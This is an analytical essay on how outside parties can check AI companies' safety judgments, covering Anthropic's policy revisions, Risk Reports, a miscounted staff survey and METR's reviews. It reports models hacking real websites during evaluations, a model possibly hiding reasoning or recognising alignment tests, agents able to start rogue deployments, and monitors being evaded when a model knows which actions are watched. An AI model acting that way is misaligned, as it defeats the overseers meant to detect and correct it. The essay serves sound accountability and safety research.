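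A numerical trigger would not remove the incentive. The company could no longer reinterpret a score, but it could choose a test that its models were less likely to trigger, or change the threshold before a model reached it. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic made the difficult determination that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy dropped that threshold, so the company no longer had to decide whether its next model met it. The policy also dropped the duty to develop a case explaining how the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so the timing does not show that Anthropic made the change to escape the duty. The new Risk Reports may also include some of what that case would have covered.

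Karnofsky does credit the old policy with a partial success. He believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from teams that had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leadership got them to cooperate. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the prospect of embarrassment is enough to get much of the work done.

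Version 3.0 puts this idea into practice with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching several ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Goals like these are easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but they require less, since a company can launch a project without making anything more secure. Anthropic has since replaced the goal of launching projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

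### People who relied on the promise

Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic treated the old one. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about its first policy for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises.

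Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a company acts dishonourably whenever it loosens a commitment. He points out that holding a company to a bad rule can make the world less safe. This is a sensible way to judge a plan, but a promise is useful to other people largely because it is supposed to hold even when the person who made it would rather do something else. A researcher who had joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to pause could not get those two years back in 2026, however well the company justified the change in its changelog.

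Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the old wording. Mowshowitz thought that abandoning the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later or changing the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They came to view it more favourably because they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred honesty about that to a commitment Anthropic would not follow.

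### Who can change the wording

Precise wording helped people notice when Anthropic and xAI fell short, but it did not stop either company from changing what it had promised. Anthropic disputes that it can change its commitments whenever it likes. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that updates follow a defined process that includes board approval. Karnofsky likewise describes the year of work behind version 3.0 as evidence that revision is difficult. The process slows changes and puts them on record, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree to them, including the people who relied on the earlier version.

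A company could limit this power by promising that no loosened rule will take effect until 90 days after it publishes the change. Under that promise, neither the March nor the May revision would have applied to Opus 4 when it came out. Anthropic would have had to meet the older terms, delay the model or openly break its promise. The drawback is that a bad rule would also stay in force for three more months. The company could repeal the notice period itself, but it would have to announce the repeal 90 days before it took effect.

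## What does publishing the reasoning make checkable?

A framework can leave a judgment with the company and still make it publish how it reached that judgment. Suppose a company announces only that its model cannot significantly help a novice make a pathogen. A critic can disagree, but has nothing specific to disagree with. If the company has to explain itself, it might write this:

1. Twenty novices spent a week trying to complete the task with the model's help, and all of them failed.
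2. These novices were at least as skilled as the people most likely to attempt an attack.
3. The testers got close to the best performance the model is capable of.
4. The model therefore gives novices no significant help.

Each of the first three statements could be false. The conclusion also might not follow from them, because even if the model enabled one novice in 20 to succeed, a trial with 20 novices would have about a 36% chance of no successes. The company still makes the decision, but a critic can point to a particular mistake, and the company has to defend a specific statement.

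### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic promises in its policy to publish its reasoning and its conclusions. A Risk Report must explain how the company chose which dangers to assess, and give the test results and other evidence for each model it covers. It must also describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the remaining risk and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold set out in its recommendations for the industry.

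In each report, Anthropic must also discuss changes to its safeguards and any safety goals it missed. If it began using a new model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since.

The August 2026 report contained a large correction of this kind. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because filters blocked dangerous answers in real time. It listed the users who could bypass the filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government staff with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate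 Anthropic's models. The list left out the about 50,000 people who had this access.

Anthropic searched the contractors' conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The contractors had no formal exemptions, so the February list may have been literally accurate, but it gave readers a badly wrong idea of how many people could use the models unfiltered. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the February report, but once Anthropic disclosed it, they could see which part of the earlier argument had failed.

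### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies borrow the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and a report by outside testers. The case allows for a year of expected improvements, after which the developer has to write a new one.

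Regulators in energy and transport faced a similar choice between rules and judgment. Developers used to demonstrate safety by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not encourage developers to think about the safety of the whole system. Safety cases let developers choose their own methods, as long as they could justify the result.

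Buhl and colleagues think this would let safety frameworks be more flexible. When nobody can specify the right test in advance, a company could promise an outcome, such as safeguards that prevent unacceptable risk, and then use a safety case to show that it had kept the promise. The reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so doubt favors caution, as it does in form D. A company that had promised a safety case before every release would clearly break its promise if it released a model without one.

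A bad safety case is harder to deal with because somebody has to judge whether its argument is convincing. If the company does this itself, Mowshowitz's complaint about "reasonable-to-us arguments" applies again. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe a process in which an independent third party typically reviews the case before the decision. They also note that critics in other industries think safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

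In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, along with one review by Anthropic colleagues and another by METR. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for future obligations under the company's policy.

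Anthropic then used the same approach in its Risk Reports. The February 2026 report has 45 pages on sabotage by AI models and lists observations that would undermine parts of its argument if Anthropic applied that argument to a later model. For example, Anthropic would have clear reason for concern if a new model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful task without being noticed. Anthropic would also need to reexamine the argument if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a sensitive setting, or if a similar model hid a lasting backdoor in the company's code.

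Anthropic wrote down what would count against its argument before it had the results, which is close to what Popper asked of scientists. The company would not have to withdraw a model because of a high SHADE-Arena score. But if it published such a score and then repeated the same argument, readers could point out that it had listed such a score as evidence against that argument.

### A survey of sixteen employees

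The February report spends only five pages on automated research, and they contain no similar list. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
4. Without full automation, the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

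Anthropic's tests gave the first step little support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would let it rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised companies because the test results they published often did not support the conclusions they drew from them. The same criticism would apply to Anthropic's conclusion if it rested on these two results alone.

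Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with improvements to the software around the model, Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

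In May 2026, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers these five pages. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and other unpublished material for the review. METR found several problems with the survey. The most basic was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have been the same whether every participant had put the chance at 45% or at one in a thousand. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

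METR called the sample size a minor issue. If 16 employees chosen at random had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. METR was more sceptical of the answers themselves, because its trials with programmers had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

The survey's framing might also have discouraged employees from rating the model highly. According to its own text, the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the next safety level, and its most important question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not those whose answers implied less risk. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations,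 had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model did not meet the threshold, but told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote in the summary of its original review that the report miscounted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not answer.

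METR also wrote an updated version of the review that assumed Anthropic would clarify that one participant had not answered directly and would add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. In that version, METR removed its objections on those two points and kept the others.

The later steps in the argument had gaps too. METR thought AI research probably was an early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this. METR also objected that AI could dangerously speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction. Readers could have found the second gap from the public text alone, because Anthropic quotes its threshold as covering models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research but argues almost entirely about full automation.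 Its main evidence on acceleration is a "low confidence" estimate that progress had been relatively steady over the past year.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have cited those months when it published the report in February. With only the evidence in that report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

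If Anthropic had published only the words "very low", METR could have agreed or disagreed, but nobody would have learned that the evidence for this plausible conclusion was weak. The weakness matters because a company that repeats the survey for its next model could get the same answer when it is no longer true.

Publication alone did not expose the miscounted answer. The sentence "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold" was specific enough to be wrong, and the model's system card disclosed the five initial answers. But METR had to correspond with Anthropic to learn that one person had never answered.

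None of this shows that Anthropic broke a commitment. It had promised to publish its reasoning, and it did.

### Eight claims about misalignment

The argument about misalignment in the August 2026 report is much more elaborate. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it does something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or contrary to its developer's intentions. The most capable models the report covers are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

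Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that affect a model across a wide range of tasks, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

risk = probability × harm × fraction not prevented

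*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the parts. It does show where a disagreement matters. If Anthropic thought its safeguards would prevent 95% of the harm, a critic thought 50%, and they agreed on everything else, the critic's estimate of the risk would be ten times as high.

Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight numbered claims. The table pairs each claim with an observation that would count against it. The observations are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

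| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In a realistic exercise, a model gets around oversight and leaves no sign in its reasoning or the logs |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A familiar kind of misbehaviour causes severe damage, or nearly does |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across many tasks is very unlikely | Researchers find a dangerous goal that affects a model's ordinary work and that earlier tests missed |
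| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Researchers find a common situation in which a model attempts something severe |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors miss most of the harmful actions that testers plant |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown misalignment across many tasks | A model deliberately trained to misbehave usually succeeds before staff can stop it |
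| 7. The analysis covers the important threats | A serious incident happens in a way that Anthropic did not analyse |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A trusted tester plants a hidden behaviour, and the company's checks miss it |

Most of these claims are about likelihood, so a single observation would rarely disprove them. If researchers found one case of something Anthropic had called very unlikely, Anthropic might have been unlucky. But it would have to raise its estimate, and readers could see which other parts of the argument depended on that estimate.

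Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if the first one, that its models lack strong covert capabilities, were false. Anthropic often reasons that a kind of misalignment is unlikely because nobody has seen it, which is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model could hide well enough that tests would expose it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%. The first claim is also among the hardest to refute, because a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them from the people looking for them.

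The fifth claim is easier to test. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would probably notice at least one attempt. If monitors had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten. But if a model could tell which of its actions the company was monitoring, all ten might go unnoticed.

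Mowshowitz could point to an actual failure in one of Anthropic's evaluations, where its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its past evaluations. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would soon notice repeated misbehaviour, though the incidents were far from catastrophic and the fifth claim is only that safeguards are "likely" to work.

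He also rejected the seventh claim. Anthropic analysed eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz thought that ruling out eight scenarios is little evidence against the ones nobody has listed, and that the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was mostly incidental to the model's goal. The seventh claim is difficult to test in advance, since refuting it would take a danger that Anthropic has not thought of.

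In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and in August it rated the risk from misalignment "low". According to The Next Web, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its own arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating, but it raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating but noticed that the claims as written do not support the old one, "very low". The eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. A reader can make this objection from the published argument, without access to Anthropic's files.

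### What a published argument can leave out

A company can write down its reasons after it has made its decision. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when it published the February report, so it had an interest in finding that the release had been safe. Its policy also allows it to wait until the next report to explain some decisions about internal models. Buhl and colleagues want developers to prepare a safety case before a major decision, when the case could still change the outcome.

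Readers can assess an argument without knowing why the company made it. For example, the miscounted survey answer was an error whatever Anthropic's motives were. But readers cannot tell whether the published reasons were the ones that persuaded the executives, or how many colleagues disagreed. With the August report, Anthropic published a review of the relevant section by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal discussions. Readers learned from this review that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. If the company also published the drafts it wrote before each decision, readers could compare the reasons in those drafts with the published ones.

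Important evidence may also be missing, as it was from METR's published assessment of AI research at Anthropic. In its review of the misalignment section, Claude described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A review of Claude models by a Claude model is hardly independent, as Claude acknowledged in the review, but Anthropic had little reason to invent criticisms of its own report.

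Readers can tell when something has been redacted, because Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction, but a summary can omit evidence without readers knowing. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February section on automated research, yet much of the evidence for it was unpublished, including the survey's questions and the details of the follow-up conversations. Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports for their transparency but note that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Access for outside reviewers can help, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

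The ratings are also vague. In April 2026, Anthropic described the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label stayed the same even though the risk had increased, and readers could not tell whether the increase was 10% or tenfold.

Numbers would be more useful for the intermediate claims than for the final rating, which would still be hard to refute because a tenfold error in the chance of a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for decades. For example, a company could state that its monitors catch at least 80% of planted sabotage attempts. If an outside team then planted 50 attempts and the monitors caught only 30, the claim would almost certainly be false, since a true rate of 80% would produce a result that bad in fewer than one in 500 such tests. Anthropic's August report already includes evaluations of its monitoring,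 so the company could make a claim like this without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

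## Can review after the decision show that a judgment was wrong?

An outside team that plants sabotage attempts to test a company's monitors is doing a form of ex post review, in which someone else examines a judgment after the company has made it. Like publishing the reasoning, this is a compromise between taking the company's word and replacing its judgment with a fixed score. A reviewer may also see evidence the company won't publish, and can ask questions that an ordinary reader cannot.

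### Checking the steps or checking the conclusion

Suppose a framework requires internal critics to examine a risk assessment before the chief executive approves it. Someone reviewing the procedure would check that the critics wrote comments and that the chief executive received them before signing. Someone reviewing the substance would read the comments and ask whether the chief executive had a good answer to them. If the critics had warned that the most important test was broken and the chief executive had approved the assessment anyway, the company would pass the procedural review and probably fail the substantive one.

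The third-party review that Anthropic promises to commission about once a year covers only procedure. The reviewer might find that Anthropic published a Risk Report late, or shared the full text with 150 employees instead of 200, but would not assess whether the report was right about the danger. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explored similar reviews for the whole industry in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An independent party would assess whether a company was following its own framework. The researchers expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money and create security risks.

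How much a compliance review can find depends on how the company worded its promise. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a reviewer can hardly say whether it has complied without forming a view about the risk. The judgment clause in form C makes the review easier to conduct, but also easier for the company to pass, because the reviewer only has to find the company's conclusion and check that the company acted on it.

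Anthropic's policy separately requires a review of a Risk Report's substance when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, any disagreements with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. The reviewer must also assess the redactions, including whether any redacted passage is relevant to a disagreement.

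These terms give reviewers a good deal of freedom. Anthropic may withhold material only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

However, the review comes late. Anthropic only has to send the reviewer a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, after executives have approved it. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust begin theirs. Even then, the policy would not oblige the company to reverse a decision if the reviewer disagreed.

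### Three reviews of the case on misalignment

METR has three times reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It began work on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in August 2025, about three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher capability threshold.

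METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that the model had never been seen to underperform on purpose. To check the answers, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A follow-up question from METR was more productive. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because it works through them in writing before it acts. That writing is less informative if training has penalised the model for what it contains, since the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such penalties was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence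 that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues, and the published version listed three. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing about them. METR considered this unlikely, and thought the model was too limited to pose a significant risk even if it did.

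In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided an unredacted version and other private material. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR published a review of each version and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This let readers see which criticisms Anthropic had faced before it made its corrections.

METR again agreed with the rating, "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was concerned that the model might recognise the alignment tests and behave differently during them. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

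The third review, in October 2026, covered the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on limits on what the models could do, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

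METR accepted the rating, but not the claim that Anthropic had good enough means of establishing it. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

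The faulty alarm matters more as models improve, because an argument that one model is too weak to cause a catastrophe will not apply to a much stronger one.

METR did not conclude in any of the three reviews that Anthropic's rating was wrong. It came closer in November, on a different subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

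The reviews mostly show that parts of an argument are false or unsupported. This does not prove the final judgment wrong, but it can still have consequences. Anthropic changed its account of how it trained Opus 4 because METR asked about it, and a company that repeats the alignment tests METR complained about has been warned about them.

### Waiting to see what happens

Events after a release may not reveal that a company underestimated the risk. Suppose a company estimates that each of its next 20 releases has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. If the estimate is right, the chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the true chance is 5% per release, the company still has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of a clean record.

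An observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely should be only about 70% confident in the company's figure after 20 harmless releases. Reaching 95% would take about 72 harmless releases in a row, or 12 years at six releases a year. By then, the company would probably have replaced its models and methods several times.

A disaster would not prove the judgment wrong either. If exactly one of the 20 releases caused serious harm, the same observer should be about 70% confident that the true chance was 5%, and about 30% confident that the company had estimated the risk correctly and been unlucky.

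Even if the estimate was wrong, it may have been reasonable given what the company knew when it made the decision. To judge this, a reviewer has to reconstruct the evidence from that time and try to ignore what happened next. This is hard after a disaster, when warnings that once looked minor seem obvious. A dated record of the evidence, the objections and the company's own forecasts would help. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, partly because this would reveal surprises.

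A bad judgment can likewise go unnoticed when the outcome is good. The lack of known misuse while Anthropic's filters were off for contractors did not make its original account of the safeguards correct.

The calculation above also assumes that someone would notice the harm. Anthropic used an AI-assisted search of transcripts to find the three incidents in which its models hacked real websites. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found these transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

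An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into somebody else's system when METR took some comfort in March from the absence of major incidents with the model. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement could still be accurate. But it shows that the absence of known incidents may be weak evidence if nobody has searched thoroughly for them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

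The fourth incident came to light before METR had read the transcripts, because Anthropic had to assemble them. A review can therefore be useful even if the reviewer finds nothing. Reviews can also produce evidence much sooner than a catastrophe would. METR has recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on known incidents and on models deliberately trained to misbehave. A company could run dozens of such tests between two releases.

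### An assessment of four companies

In these reviews, METR started from an argument Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, instead made its own assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI.

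METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to detect and shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

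An independent assessment of this kind is harder for a company to steer than a review of the company's own report. A reviewer who starts with eight claims written by Anthropic may concentrate on those and overlook an issue they leave out. METR's assessment also covered a period rather than a particular release, so it could include models that the public had never used. It did not test each company's formal risk determinations, but it gives outsiders something to compare them with.

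The four companies had no right to approve the report before publication, but any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before agreeing to the release of its private information. Readers know that four companies completed the pilot, but they can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after an embarrassing finding.

METR was unusually open about other compromises. It let companies redact or anonymise private information, and mentioned this in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

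### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

The terms on which METR publishes have varied a great deal.

| Publication | What companies could do to it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no modifications |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact private information or leave the pilot silently | Some supporting details came out |
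| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Redact any private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the 2025 pilot, METR understood Anthropic's check as a way to prevent leaks, not as a chance to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic had much broader rights over the October 2026 review. It allowed publication of a review that called its report "far from adequate", which is some evidence that it does not use its veto to suppress criticism. But outsiders would have trouble learning of a vetoed review, so they cannot tell from the published ones how often companies use a veto this way.

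Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it could have blocked, but it removed much of the evidence from the November assessment. METR had seen far more by November, which helps explain the difference. A reviewer with access to the company is more likely than one who reads only a report to base its conclusions on facts the company will not release. Better access can therefore make the conclusions more reliable but harder to justify publicly.

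In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had begun. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would study the private information and share their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

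Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. METR may also disclose whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether a finding depends significantly on what was removed. In the November assessment, METR used that right to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they concealed.

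These terms would expose an attempt to make METR's verdict look better supported than it is, but they don't let readers check the verdict themselves. If the best evidence is secret and METR says that a risk is low, the public is relying on METR's judgment instead of the company's. That is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent enough for people to trust it.

### Social ties, money and the power to leave

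Gyges (2026), who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at a company they audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

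Anthropic's policy would exclude some of these relationships in the reviews it requires. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The policy does not exclude friends, and friendship may be the more common problem in a small field where people often move between the same few organisations.

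Gyges is also concerned about METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on that one grant. But a large budget makes METR more independent of Anthropic only if most of the money comes from people without a stake in the company.

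METR is also small, with, by Gyges's count, about 35 staff to Anthropic's thousands. Gyges doubts that it could even record what the company is doing. Six people can examine an argument and follow up on its weakest steps, but they could not watch every training run. They would still have to rely on Anthropic's logs and on employees who come forward.

METR's own account suggests that Anthropic's power to end the arrangement may matter more than the other objections, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR explained in the Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the silent exit option and which redactions it resisted. In its policy, Anthropic warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Although METR can pay its staff without Anthropic's money,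 it needs Anthropic's permission to inspect the company's models.

The reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. It corrected a claim about training, exposed a missing survey answer and criticised the misalignment report while Anthropic could still have blocked publication. But it has agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may find it easier to criticise a method than to tell people it works closely with that their models are dangerous.

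A second reviewer with different ties could help distinguish these explanations. If it examined the same private evidence and also called the risk low, METR's friendships would be a less plausible reason for the agreement. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has had early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. But to provide a second opinion, at least two evaluators would need to assess the same question. Dividing the questions between them would only add expertise.

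### Auditors by the end of the year

Companies across the industry are also beginning to promise outside review. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They will also form internal safety teams.

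This commitment is procedural and has a deadline, so a company without an auditor on January 1 will have broken it, however dangerous it thinks its models are. But the accord is voluntary, and hiring an auditor is not enough, because a company might choose one with little access or allow it to report only to the board.

The auditors will also need something to audit against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for assessing whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

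Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. If the standards cover only those controls, an auditor could confirm that a company has a committee for judging its models, and that the committee met before each release and kept minutes. The auditor would not have to say whether the committee judged any of the models correctly.

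## Can the law hold a company to its own judgment?

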